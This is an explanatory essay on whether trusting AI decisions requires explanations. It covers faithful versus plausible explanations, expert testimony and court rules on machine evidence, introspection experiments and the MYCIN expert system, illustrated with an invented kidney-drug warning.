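# Explainability as a condition for trusting AI decisions

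## What it means to explain, to justify and to trust a decision

Explainability in artificial intelligence (AI) is the degree to which people can understand how a system works and why it produced a particular output. The subject grew as banks, courts and hospitals took up software that its users, and sometimes its programmers, could not understand. Many researchers assume that people will trust such software once it comes with explanations. *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021) quotes a dozen papers that make this claim, and concludes that the experiments do not support it as a general rule. Whether people *ought* to withhold trust until they have an explanation is a separate and harder question, partly because "explain", "justify" and "trust" can each mean several things.

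### One warning, drawn as a tree

A doctor orders ibuprofen for a hospital patient with a sore knee, and the hospital's software displays advice against it. The patient already takes an ACE inhibitor, which lowers blood pressure, and a diuretic, which makes the body shed water. Ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), and prescribers call the combination of these three types of drug the "triple whammy" because it can harm the kidneys.

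The patient is invented, but the situation is common. bpac NZ's *Avoiding the triple whammy in primary care* reports that 115,980 people in New Zealand were on long-term treatment with a diuretic and either an ACE inhibitor or a closely related drug, an ARB, in 2017, and that pharmacies dispensed an NSAID to 23% of them. AIHW's *Medicines for chronic kidney disease* estimates that between 1.5% and 2.6% of Australians with chronic kidney disease had a potentially inappropriate prescription for all three types of drug.

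The case for the warning looks like this:

```
CONCLUSION: Do not give this patient ibuprofen.
|
+-- 1. The patient's kidneys work poorly.
|      +-- The laboratory reported a filtration rate of 28.
|      +-- A rate below 30 means stage 4 or 5 kidney disease.
|
+-- 2. The patient takes an ACE inhibitor and a diuretic.
|      +-- Both drugs are on the medication record.
|
+-- 3. Adding ibuprofen to these raises the risk of kidney injury.
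|      +-- Guidelines: adding an NSAID to them raises the risk.
|      +-- Ibuprofen is an NSAID.
|
+-- 4. Another painkiller would serve.
       +-- Guidelines: acetaminophen is an alternative to NSAIDs.
       +-- The record shows no reason to avoid acetaminophen.
```

The numbered lines are **sub-conclusions**, intermediate claims that a reader can examine one at a time. The lines at the tips are **premises**, where the reasoning stops, and anyone who accepts them does so on evidence or authority. A **step** is the move from a group of claims to the claim they support. This tree has five steps, the last from the four sub-conclusions to the **conclusion**. The whole tree is a **reasoning chain**, even though it branches. A **verifier** is anyone or anything that judges whether a step or an answer is correct. Here it could be a pharmacist, a second model or a ten-line program.

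A verifier can look up the laboratory value for the kidneys and its date in a minute. Checking whether the value reflects how well the kidneys are working takes longer, because the laboratory usually estimates the filtration rate from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. KDIGO (2024), the international body that writes guidelines on kidney disease, warns that this estimate can be misleading, for instance when a patient's condition is changing quickly. Where accuracy matters, KDIGO suggests adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, or measuring filtration directly.

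To check the two drugs, the verifier can read the record but should then ask the patient. According to KDIGO, any medication review includes getting an accurate list from the patient and resolving differences between that list and the record. Some doctors tell kidney patients to stop these drugs during a dehydrating illness, and the most commonly reported problem with that advice is that patients never restart them. The record may therefore list an ACE inhibitor that the patient no longer takes.

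The third sub-conclusion rests on published research that a curious reader can explore in depth. Kunitsu, Hira and colleagues (2025), in *NSAID-Induced acute kidney injury risk in patients on renin-angiotensin system inhibitors*, followed 41,904 Japanese patients who added an NSAID to the other two kinds of drug. Acute kidney injury occurred at a rate of 20.0 per 1,000 person-years, against 9.6 in patients on the two drugs alone. When the researchers compared patients with themselves at earlier dates, to remove the effect of fixed differences between people, NSAID use was associated with 44% higher odds of injury. Medsafe (2013), New Zealand's medicines regulator, cites a 31% increase in risk over the two-drug combination, and an 82% increase in the first 30 days. *Frequency and Profiles of Drug Combinations Constituting the Triple Whammy in Japan* cites a meta-analysis of over two million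 people that put the risk at about double. All these sources report a higher risk with the three-drug combination, but their estimates of the increase differ.

Only 262 of the Japanese patients took ibuprofen. None of them had a kidney injury, but this is not reassuring, because their combined follow-up was less than eight years, in which the study's average rate would predict about 0.15 cases. The claim about ibuprofen in particular therefore depends on the premise that it behaves like other NSAIDs. The mechanism gives some support for that. NSAIDs narrow the vessel that brings blood into the kidney's filters, ACE inhibitors widen the vessel that carries it out, and diuretics reduce the volume of fluid, so all three can lower the filtering pressure. A simple program might be a poor verifier here. According to bpac NZ, interaction checkers in doctors' software generally look only for problems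 between two drugs. A warning about one of the pairs should still appear, though.

The remaining sub-conclusion concerns the other painkiller. KDIGO lists acetaminophen (paracetamol) as a possible alternative to NSAIDs, with the general caution that alternatives may be less potent. Suppose the patient has tried it, the knee still hurts, and the next option is an opioid. According to the same guideline, careful NSAID use under a kidney specialist may then be preferable. The conclusion could therefore be wrong even though the first three sub-conclusions hold. The practical benefit of the tree is that a doctor can identify which part of the warning they disagree with.

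### Explaining and justifying

The tree doesn't describe how the software arrived at its warning. Suppose the hospital built the software by fitting a model to ten years of past prescriptions, and it warns against ibuprofen in this case because the patient's bed is on the kidney ward, where doctors hardly ever order the drug. The warning is still right for the reasons shown in the tree.

A **justification** is an account of why a decision is right, whatever produced it. An **explanation** is an account of why a system or a person reached it. In the imagined hospital, the tree justifies the decision well but doesn't explain how it was actually reached. The true explanation is that the bed is on the kidney ward, which is a terrible justification because a patient with healthy kidneys will get that bed when the other wards are full.

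In everyday speech, people do not separate explaining a decision from justifying it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists what people use explanations for: learning to predict better, testing whether the explainer understands, teaching, assigning blame, justifying and persuading. A doctor who asks "why?" might want an explanation for any of these purposes.

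Researchers who study explanations of AI systems also distinguish **plausibility** from **faithfulness**. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Neither guarantees the other. For example, developers can add a second component that learns from explanations written by people and produces text in the same style. Its output will tend to sound right, but nothing ties it to how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying reasons for the model's own.

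*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that even an objectively correct account is unfaithful if the model reached the same answer in a different way. The ibuprofen tree in the imagined hospital is unfaithful for this reason.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly mattered to its answer. It is built to highlight random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without, because highlights on meaningful words go with right answers. Yet every highlight would misrepresent what mattered to the model's answer. The case is contrived, but it shows that a study in which people perform better with explanations cannot settle whether the explanations are true. Jacovi and Goldberg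 also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any account short enough to read leaves something out.

### Opaque models and chains of thought

Engineers can inspect every number in a neural network and still have to guess at its reasoning. The network turns its input into numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers until it produces an output. Nobody writes the weights. Training starts with roughly random values and adjusts them, example by example, to make the output less wrong. A large language model has billions of weights. Each one affects many different outputs, and none is labelled with a reason such as "the kidneys work poorly".

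A model is **opaque** when the people who rely on it cannot follow how it gets from input to output. This definition does not depend on whether the model is secret or what type it is. Ferrario and Loi (2022) remark in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* that a decision tree with a thousand nodes is arguably no easier to understand than other models, even though decision trees, which are flow charts of simple questions, are the textbook example of a transparent model.

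Language models seem to offer a way around this because they can write out their reasoning. A **chain of thought** is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. The model produces text one small piece at a time and computes each piece from all the text before it. Given the ibuprofen order, it might write out all four sub-conclusions and then the warning. The written reasoning can influence the warning because it comes first, but it doesn't have to, and the same opaque calculation produces every word of the reasoning.

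A chain of thought is a candidate explanation, and somebody has to test whether it is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, so they have to use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. When *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) reviewed the field, there was no agreed measure of faithfulness, and researchers had already published cases in which a model's stated reasoning was unfaithful.

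### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

**Reliance** is acting on a system's output, while **trust**, as Kästner and colleagues use the word, is an attitude towards the system. A doctor who cancels an ibuprofen prescription because hospital policy makes every software warning binding relies on the software, even if she thinks it's rubbish.

**Trustworthiness** is a property of a system relative to a particular person and context. On one definition, a system is trustworthy to someone if it works properly in that context and the person would be justified in believing that it does. Because of the second condition, a new cancer detector can be trustworthy to the engineer who knows it in detail but not to his oncologist friend, who knows nothing about its inner workings. People may also trust a system that is not trustworthy, as when a judge puts great faith in a racist assessment tool, or distrust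 one that is, as when an elderly driver distrusts a navigation system he knows to be reliable.

Ferrario and Loi work with a leaner idea of trust, which they take over from earlier philosophers. To trust someone is to rely on them without monitoring them, or with very little monitoring. A parent who trusts the babysitter doesn't phone every half hour. They sort physicians who use a medical AI system by how much they monitor it and by whether they have a well-founded belief that it is trustworthy:

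| | Little monitoring | Much monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-founded belief** | Has used the system many times and knows its typical errors | Finds the system useful, but watches for errors a skilled physician should spot |
| **No such belief** | Likes the interface and has heard good things from colleagues | Started the job days ago and has never used the system |

The physician at the top left has the kind of trust worth wanting. Explanations would promote it only if they supported the belief that the system is reliable and, through that belief, led the physician to monitor it less. Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations do either. Testing establishes reliability, and a model that comes with explanations but has faced few test cases deserves no more confidence than an unexplained one that has succeeded on many more, and more varied, cases. Reading an explanation is itself monitoring.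 The doctor who works through the four branches of the ibuprofen tree is checking the software, so on this account she trusts it less at that moment than the colleague who clicks "accept".

She may also catch a mistake that the colleague lets through. In the two philosophers' own example, a dermatologist disagrees with an AI system about whether a skin lesion is cancer. The system is on average more accurate than physicians of his experience, so he hesitates to overrule it. Then he looks at a display of the parts of the image that contributed most to its output, sees that they are well away from the lesion, and goes with his own judgment. The display doesn't improve the software, but it does improve the pair made up of the software and the dermatologist, so the patient has more reason to trust the pair. This leads to what the philosophers call an apparent paradox: for the public to trust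 AI, it must be able to trust at least some users not to trust AI fully.

Kästner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. An accurate explanation can give a person grounds for believing that a system works properly, which helps to meet the second condition in their definition and so makes the system more trustworthy to that person. Her actual trust may not rise, however. It might already be as high as it can go, she might not understand the explanation, or the explanation might expose a fault, in which case her trust ought to fall. They cite one experiment in which too much information eroded trust and another in which explanations either had no effect on trust or reduced it.

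Both arguments are conceptual, and each depends heavily on its pair of definitions. Someone who thinks of trust as confidence will object that a doctor who has checked fifty warnings and found them sound trusts the software more afterwards. Ferrario and Loi reply that explanations can raise later trust only if developers used them to make the system more reliable, and that ordinary testing must then confirm the gain. That seems right about developers, but it is less clear that it answers the objection about the doctor, whose fifty checks are a small test record of their own. On any of these definitions, "more trust" is a poor target. A hospital should want **appropriate reliance**, which means that its doctors accept the software's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

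### Four views

People who agree on all these definitions still disagree about what to demand of an AI system before acting on its output. Some think trust requires a chain of reasons, like the ibuprofen tree, that ends in premises the doctor already accepts. Others think a tested record is enough, so she can do without the tree if the warnings have proved right often enough on similar patients. Among those who want reasons, some insist on the ones that actually produced the warning, and would reject the tree if the warning came from the bed's location. Others ask only for reasons that somebody can check, and would accept the tree wherever it came from. The choice between these views depends largely on how doubt about each step adds up along a chain, how well people and programs can check the steps, whether the reasoning a model writes down determined its answer, and whether explanations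 help people catch errors.

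## Why people believe experts who give reasons

Most patients could not check the doctor's reasons for advising against ibuprofen. They know which pills they take, but they would have to trust her about what a filtration rate of 28 means and what three drugs together do to a kidney. Many would still believe her, and more readily because she had given reasons. It isn't obvious that they should, since a reason they cannot assess seems to be one more thing to take on trust.

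### Believing without having the evidence

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that lay people often have to believe experts whose reasons they can't assess, and that doing so is rational. Suppose an expert, A, has good evidence for a claim and a layman, B, has none. B can still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons, such as knowing that A has spent years investigating the question. Hardwig thinks this is an odd kind of reason, because it is evidence about A and not about the claim. Learning that A has studied the claim doesn't strengthen the case for it. Similarly, a chain of people citing one another proves nothing unless it ends with someone who has the evidence.

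A layperson who believes an expert hasn't done the research and may be unable to do it, to judge the expert's evidence, or even to understand that evidence. Hardwig uses himself as an example. He believes that relativity physics is correct, but he struggled with freshman calculus and can't read the books that support his belief. He argues that the layperson's belief is still rational, because otherwise most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

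Hardwig then argues against the ideal of thinking for oneself, because someone who followed it on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A layman, B, can raise objections to what an expert, A, says, and one of them might be devastating, but only someone with A's training can tell, so B ought to let A decide. Hardwig makes an exception for objections to A personally, such as that A is lying, has a stake in the outcome or is protecting colleagues. He thinks these matter more to a layman than to a fellow expert, who can test A's arguments directly.

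Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics article with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps another 50 on collecting data, then examined more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the article. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence for them, or the knowledge belongs to the community rather than to any single member.

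Anyone who refuses to trust an AI decision until they have personally followed all the reasoning is therefore applying a standard they don't apply to physics. But Hardwig's argument only works if a layperson has good reasons to think that someone is an expert, and it offers little help when experts disagree. A layperson who can't rank the experts must suspend belief or choose on grounds that Hardwig admits are not rational.

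### Judging the arguer

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, starts from that situation. A novice listens to two people who both claim expertise and contradict each other, and he has no opinions of his own on the subject that he is willing to rely on. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that he might use:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
- agreement from other experts;
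- assessments of the two by people qualified to judge them, including degrees and licences;
- signs of interest or bias;
- the experts' track records.

An expert's arguments are hard for a novice to use. Goldman calls a claim "esoteric" if it belongs to the expert's field and the novice can't tell whether it is true, and "exoteric" if it lies outside the field, where the novice may be able to find out. Esoteric claims make up much of a typical expert argument, and the novice also has trouble judging whether they would support the conclusion if they were true. A listener who can do both has what Goldman calls *direct* argumentative justification. He believes the conclusion because he has grounds for believing the premises and for thinking that they support it.

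*Indirect* argumentative justification comes from watching how the experts argue. Suppose one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of evidence the other presents, and the other offers none in return. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are correct, but he may still reason that the best explanation is that the first expert knows more, and is therefore more likely to be right.

Goldman says he does not mean mere debating skill, but a novice will often struggle to tell the difference. An expert who answers quickly and smoothly may have thought through the objections beforehand, or may be a well-coached witness, so Goldman treats speed and polish as weak signs of expertise. They should count for even less with a language model, which can answer any objection fluently within seconds, whether or not the answer is good.

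Agreement from other experts can also mislead, and Goldman uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence, to show how. Call the disputed claim H. When expert X endorses H, the novice should multiply his odds on H by this fraction:

```
P(X endorses H, if H is true)
------------------------------
P(X endorses H, if H is false)
```

If a second expert, Y, agrees, he should multiply again, by a fraction that takes X's endorsement into account:

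```
P(Y endorses H, if X does and H is true)
-----------------------------------------
P(Y endorses H, if X does and H is false)
```

In an invented example, the novice starts at even odds, and X endorses 80% of the true claims in the field and 20% of the false ones. X's endorsement multiplies the odds by four, which raises the novice's confidence to 80%. If Y is a disciple who agrees with X whether X is right or wrong, the novice should stay at 80%, however many such disciples agree. The same holds if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as Y is equally likely to do so when X is right and when X is wrong. If Y instead agrees with 90% of X's correct claims and only 45% of the mistaken ones, Y's agreement doubles the odds to eight to one, or about 89% confidence.

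Evidence of bias is often easier to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. But a novice will have trouble noticing a bias that a whole field shares.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Using them seems to require the novice to judge the expert's past answers, which he isn't competent to do. Goldman replies that a claim only experts can assess at one time may be one that anyone can check later. It takes an astronomer to predict an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can see whether it happens. Likewise, a car owner who couldn't have diagnosed the fault can tell that the car now starts. Experts who have proved themselves in this way can then vouch for others.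 The method has practical limits, since a juror can't go out and research a witness's history.

Goldman complains that Hardwig leaves the layman's trust "blind". This is slightly unfair to Hardwig's 1985 paper, which allows the layman to consult other experts and look for bias. Goldman does go further, by showing how a novice can acquire reasons for trusting an expert without relying on another expert's word. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* replies to this whole line of work and argues that philosophers should give the problem up.

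### What reasons do for a listener who cannot check them

In the last example, Y's agreement was evidence for X's conclusion because Y was more likely to disagree when X was wrong. According to Goldman, this can happen when Y listens to X's reasons, looks for objections that X never considered, and finds that they fail. If X gives only a conclusion, Y must either redo the work or accept the conclusion unchecked. A doctor who writes "filtration rate 28, on an ACE inhibitor and a diuretic" in the notes lets the pharmacist, the kidney specialist and the next doctor on the ward contradict her. The patient can benefit without understanding the notes, but only if someone competent reads them and would speak up about a mistake. If no other expert has read them, the lack of objections is not evidence that the doctor is right.

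Listeners can check some of an expert's reasons for themselves. A patient, for example, knows whether he still takes a diuretic. If his doctor gets this wrong, he has found a false premise and learned something about how carefully she put the rest of her reasoning together. If half of the checkable claims in a long report are false, a reader who checks three of them at random will find at least one false claim about seven times out of eight. Spot checks like this are good at exposing carelessness and fraud, but they are much worse at finding a single mistaken step, and they miss claims that only an expert can check.

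A listener can also use the reasons to see where the expert's competence ends. A kidney specialist can say with authority what ibuprofen would do to a patient's kidneys, but when she adds that acetaminophen will be enough for his knee, she is guessing about a pain he knows better than she does. If she had said only "don't take ibuprofen", he couldn't have separated the two claims. Hardwig asks laymen to defer to experts on matters within their expertise, so a layman who wants to follow that advice has to find out which matters those are.

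In all these ways, the reasons help by justifying the decision, and they would help just as much if the doctor had decided on a hunch and worked out the argument afterwards.

### When people misreport their own reasons

There is good evidence that people often give mistaken reasons for their choices without realising it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a stall where shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, and picked the best. From left to right, the pairs were chosen by 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the shoppers. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everybody denied that it had influenced them when the researchers asked directly.

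In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words and later answered seemingly unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were asked to name a detergent, to see whether they would say "Tide". Across a set of such pairs, memorising the words raised the share of students who gave the target answer from 10% to 20%. The students tended to give other reasons for their answers, such as that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

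Nisbett and Wilson theorize that people asked why they did something often don't observe the cause. Instead, they supply one that sounds likely, drawing on the same common knowledge a stranger would use. In support, Nisbett and Wilson report that outsiders who only read a description of an experiment gave much the same explanations as the participants. If they are right, a sincere person can give a highly plausible explanation that is not at all faithful to the real cause.

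Critics have questioned how much the experiments prove. In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), Ben Newell and David Shanks argue that the position of the stockings was probably not the immediate cause of the choice. Shoppers who work along a row may tend to prefer whatever they examined last. If so, they were right to say they had judged the stockings and not their location. More generally, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report their thoughts fairly accurately while working on a task, and go wrong mainly when an interviewer asks them later about causes they never attended to.

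In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three of the trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of these trials. Even when the count included people who said afterwards that they had suspected something, the figure was no more than 26%.

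The rest explained a choice they had not made. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any, so earrings were not why he chose her, whatever the real reason was. The researchers compared these explanations with explanations of real choices and found no clear difference in how emotional, specific or certain they were.

The effect, which the researchers call choice blindness, has held up in other settings. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), the same group had 180 supermarket customers choose between two jams or two teas, then swapped the samples before asking for a second taste. The customers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), 160 people responded to statements in a survey on moral questions, and the researchers then secretly reversed two of the statements. 69% of the people missed at least one reversal,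 and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier.

In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment, but an interviewer helped some participants recall how they had made each choice before they saw the photograph again. Those participants detected 80% of the swaps. Careful questioning can therefore give people some access to how they made a decision, but few patients question their doctors this way.

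None of these experiments studied experts at work. The subjects were shoppers and students expressing mild preferences about things that hardly mattered to them, and a doctor following an explicit procedure may well know her reasons better than they did. Even if she misreports them, the reasons she gives may still justify her decision, just as the ibuprofen tree justified a warning that was actually based on the bed's location.

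### Skill that nobody can put into words

Some experts have the opposite problem of judging well without being able to say how. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied errors in intuitive judgement, while his colleague in the field Gary Klein studied professionals such as fire commanders who seemed to make excellent decisions in seconds. After years on opposite sides of the subject, they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), which discusses nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not describe how they did it. Researchers went through particular cases with them and identified a set of cues. Some had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

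Kahneman and Klein agree on two conditions for trusting such intuitions. The environment must be regular enough that the cues available to the expert go with particular outcomes. The expert must also have had a chance to learn these regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The nurses meet both conditions fairly well. People who pick individual shares or make long-range political forecasts fail the first, and no amount of experience will make up for it. The expert's own confidence is a poor guide. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman felt sure of his assessments of officer candidates even after follow-up data had shown that the assessments predicted almost nothing.

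An outsider can check whether these two conditions hold without hearing the expert's reasons. This is an important but narrow exception to the idea that trust needs reasons. A professional may meet the conditions for one part of the job but not for another, and may not notice when moving from the first to the second. If the professional gave reasons, that boundary would be easier to see.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that demanding reasons from experts can do harm. His *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022) builds on philosopher Onora O'Neill's remark that transparency encourages deception because people hide their real reasons and invent others for the public. Nguyen thinks the honest response may be worse. Experts often have reasons that only other experts can understand. If they must justify every action to the public, they can stay honest by doing only what the public will understand,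 but then they can't use their finer judgement. He makes a similar argument about communities whose members share an understanding they can't easily explain to outsiders.

Suppose a hospital required neonatal nurses to cite a published sign of infection before calling a doctor. A nurse who sensed that something was wrong could give an unfaithful explanation by citing a sign that had not prompted her concern, or she could wait for a published sign to appear and risk the baby's life. A sensible hospital would let her call a doctor on a hunch, since an inexpensive blood test can then show whether the baby has an infection.

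Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes corruption and bias, and he doesn't conclude that experts should answer to nobody. His point is that transparency also does harm, and how much depends a good deal on who hears the reasons. His argument is strongest against making experts satisfy the general public, and much weaker against making the nurse explain herself to another nurse.

### How courts demand reasons

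Jurors are novices who must choose between experts, so courts have had to make rules for the problem Goldman describes. Goldman recounts that from 1923, American courts could ask whether a scientific method had gained general acceptance in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court replaced this test with a broader inquiry whose factors include general acceptance and peer review.

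Four years later the court considered what to do about an expert who uses respectable evidence but draws a conclusion that goes beyond it. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on PCBs, chemicals in the fluid of the transformers he worked on. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed a different type of cancer after researchers injected them with massive doses of PCBs. The experts also cited four studies of exposed workers, but in one of these the researchers were unwilling to say that PCBs had caused the deaths they found.

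The trial judge excluded the testimony, and the Supreme Court upheld his decision. It held that judges need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's own say-so, and that a judge may find "simply too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered". The experts had real data and credentials but could not defend the step from their data to their opinion, and the judge could see this only because they had disclosed what they were relying on.

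Justice Stevens disagreed with part of this. The experts had said that the studies, taken together, supported their conclusion, and he did not think it unscientific for experienced professionals to weigh all the evidence at once. Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, and a judge who tests each one separately may throw out a good argument. But an expert with no good argument would also claim to have weighed all the evidence.

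Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the party offering an expert must show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. The rule protects the jury from opinions it can't evaluate, whereas European rights to an explanation belong to the person affected by a decision. Judge Furman chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026) recalls that a 2023 amendment wrote the standard of proof, more likely than not, into the rule because many courts had been treating these requirements as matters for the jury to weigh.

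Under an official note from 2000, witnesses who rely mainly on experience must explain how that experience leads to their conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis and how they applied it to the facts. The neonatal nurses could not have explained how their experience led to their conclusions before the researchers interviewed them. Kahneman and Klein's conditions would have helped explain why that experience was a sufficient basis.

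Opposing lawyers may also find out how an expert reached an opinion. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes an engineer who testified for 3M after a fatal explosion in Houston. During his deposition, he produced about 350 pages of ChatGPT history, although the court had not compelled him to. The history included a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury assigned 3M 30% of the fault in a $61.5 million verdict. Nobody can say how much the chat history contributed, but the request suggests that the expert chose his conclusion before looking for reasons. In a Connecticut case, a federal magistrate judge ordered a party to disclose its expert's AI prompts as part of her methodology. That order is on hold while a district judge reviews it.

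Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert uses AI to form an opinion. Furman explains that it doesn't clearly apply when nobody testifies as an expert, for instance when a witness presents the result of a facial recognition search but did nothing more than press the button. The committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. The original version would have applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting.

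Some commenters wanted to require an expert to explain AI evidence to the jury in every case, while others thought unbiased validation tests could establish its reliability without one. The committee's revised draft ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but would let a judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. It also keeps the four requirements, so it would be hard to accuse the committee of holding AI to a higher standard than people.

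The draft's accompanying note says that if nobody can explain how an opaque model reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party offering the result has not shown the method to be reliable. That party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the developers trained the system and by proving a low error rate, for example with validation studies. A good test record can therefore substitute for an explanation of the particular decision, although the judge would also consider whether the tests resembled the case at hand and whether independent evaluators had examined the system. Even then, the note says, the other side can't cross-examine a machine. It suggests that judges consider warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

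None of this is law. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided to consult technical experts before seeking another round of comment on the revised draft. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that panellists at the Boston hearing on 15 October struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software. By 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

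For now, no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, according to the abstract of a forthcoming article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, posted on Legal Theory Blog in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). The article's title proposes a "hearsay solution", referring to the rule that generally keeps out statements made outside court when a party offers them to prove what they assert. The committee had thought that rule unlikely to apply because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine whoever made the statement.

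## The view that trust needs a chain of reasons ending in trusted premises

Some AI researchers think a person should act on a system's output only if the system can give its reasons, then the reasons behind those, and so on down to premises the person already accepts. This is stricter than the standard for expert witnesses in American courts, who have to connect their data to their opinions. Some software partly met the researchers' standard in the 1970s.

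### MYCIN

MYCIN was a Stanford University program that helped doctors identify the bacteria behind a serious infection and choose antibiotics. It was an **expert system**, a program built by asking specialists what they know and writing it down as if–then rules. MYCIN had several hundred rules, and most carried a number for the strength of the evidence. For example, if an organism is round and gram-negative (it fails to hold a certain dye), one rule gives a strength of 0.8 to the conclusion that it is *Neisseria*.

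The program worked backwards. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could do so and treated their conditions as new questions, which it settled with further rules or by asking the doctor. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. At that moment, part of its reasoning looked like this:

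```
Which organism is it?
|
+-- Rule 003 needs to know: Which family is it from?
    |
    +-- Rule 037 has four conditions:
        +-- It is gram-negative.         Yes: the doctor's answer.
        +-- It is rod-shaped.            Yes.
        +-- It can live with or          Probably: Rule 027.
        |   without oxygen.
        +-- The patient did not catch    Not yet known.
            it in hospital.
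```

A doctor who wondered why this mattered could type WHY. MYCIN then displayed Rule 037, with the conditions it had already established and the one it was asking about. Typing WHY again moved up a level, to Rule 003 and the reason for wanting the organism's family. Typing HOW moved down, to the basis for a condition already established. When the doctor in the example asked about the oxygen, MYCIN cited Rule 027 and the strength of the evidence. When she asked about the dye, it displayed "You said so" and the number of the question she had answered. On this view of trust, the chain ends in an ideal place there, because the doctor supplied the premise herself.

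MYCIN could do this because it recorded every goal it pursued, every rule it tried and, when a rule failed, the condition responsible. This record also let it explain omissions. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983), William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN team, prints a session in which the doctor asks whether the program had considered steroids. It replies that one rule would have used that fact, but that it already "knew" the patient was not on them. It had inferred this from the doctor's earlier answer that the patient had no general weakness to infection. A doctor who had given that answer carelessly could see its effect at once.

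These explanations were faithful, because MYCIN printed the rules it had actually run. Few explanations of modern AI systems can claim as much.

### What doctors said they wanted

Researchers who built medical consultation programs suspected that doctors would refuse advice from a computer that couldn't explain itself. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), Teach and Shortliffe surveyed 146 physicians: 85 who had signed up for a course on medical computing and 61 who worked at Stanford or in affiliated practices nearby. The physicians rated 15 possible requirements for a consultation program on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

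The program's ability to explain its decisions scored highest, at 1.42. The requirement that it never make an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45, and the requirement that it become the standard for acceptable medical practice scored lowest, at −0.80.

The survey can't show that doctors cared more about explanations than about accuracy, because nobody asked them to choose between a program that explains itself and one that is right more often. Doctors know that their best colleagues make mistakes, so they had no reason to demand perfection from a computer. Teach and Shortliffe go too far when they write that physicians will reject a program that gives advice dogmatically even if it is impressively accurate. They found that a group of doctors around one university, many of them keen enough on computers to take a course, said they wanted explanations. Of the doctors outside the course who received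 the questionnaire, 41% returned it.

### What the rules left out

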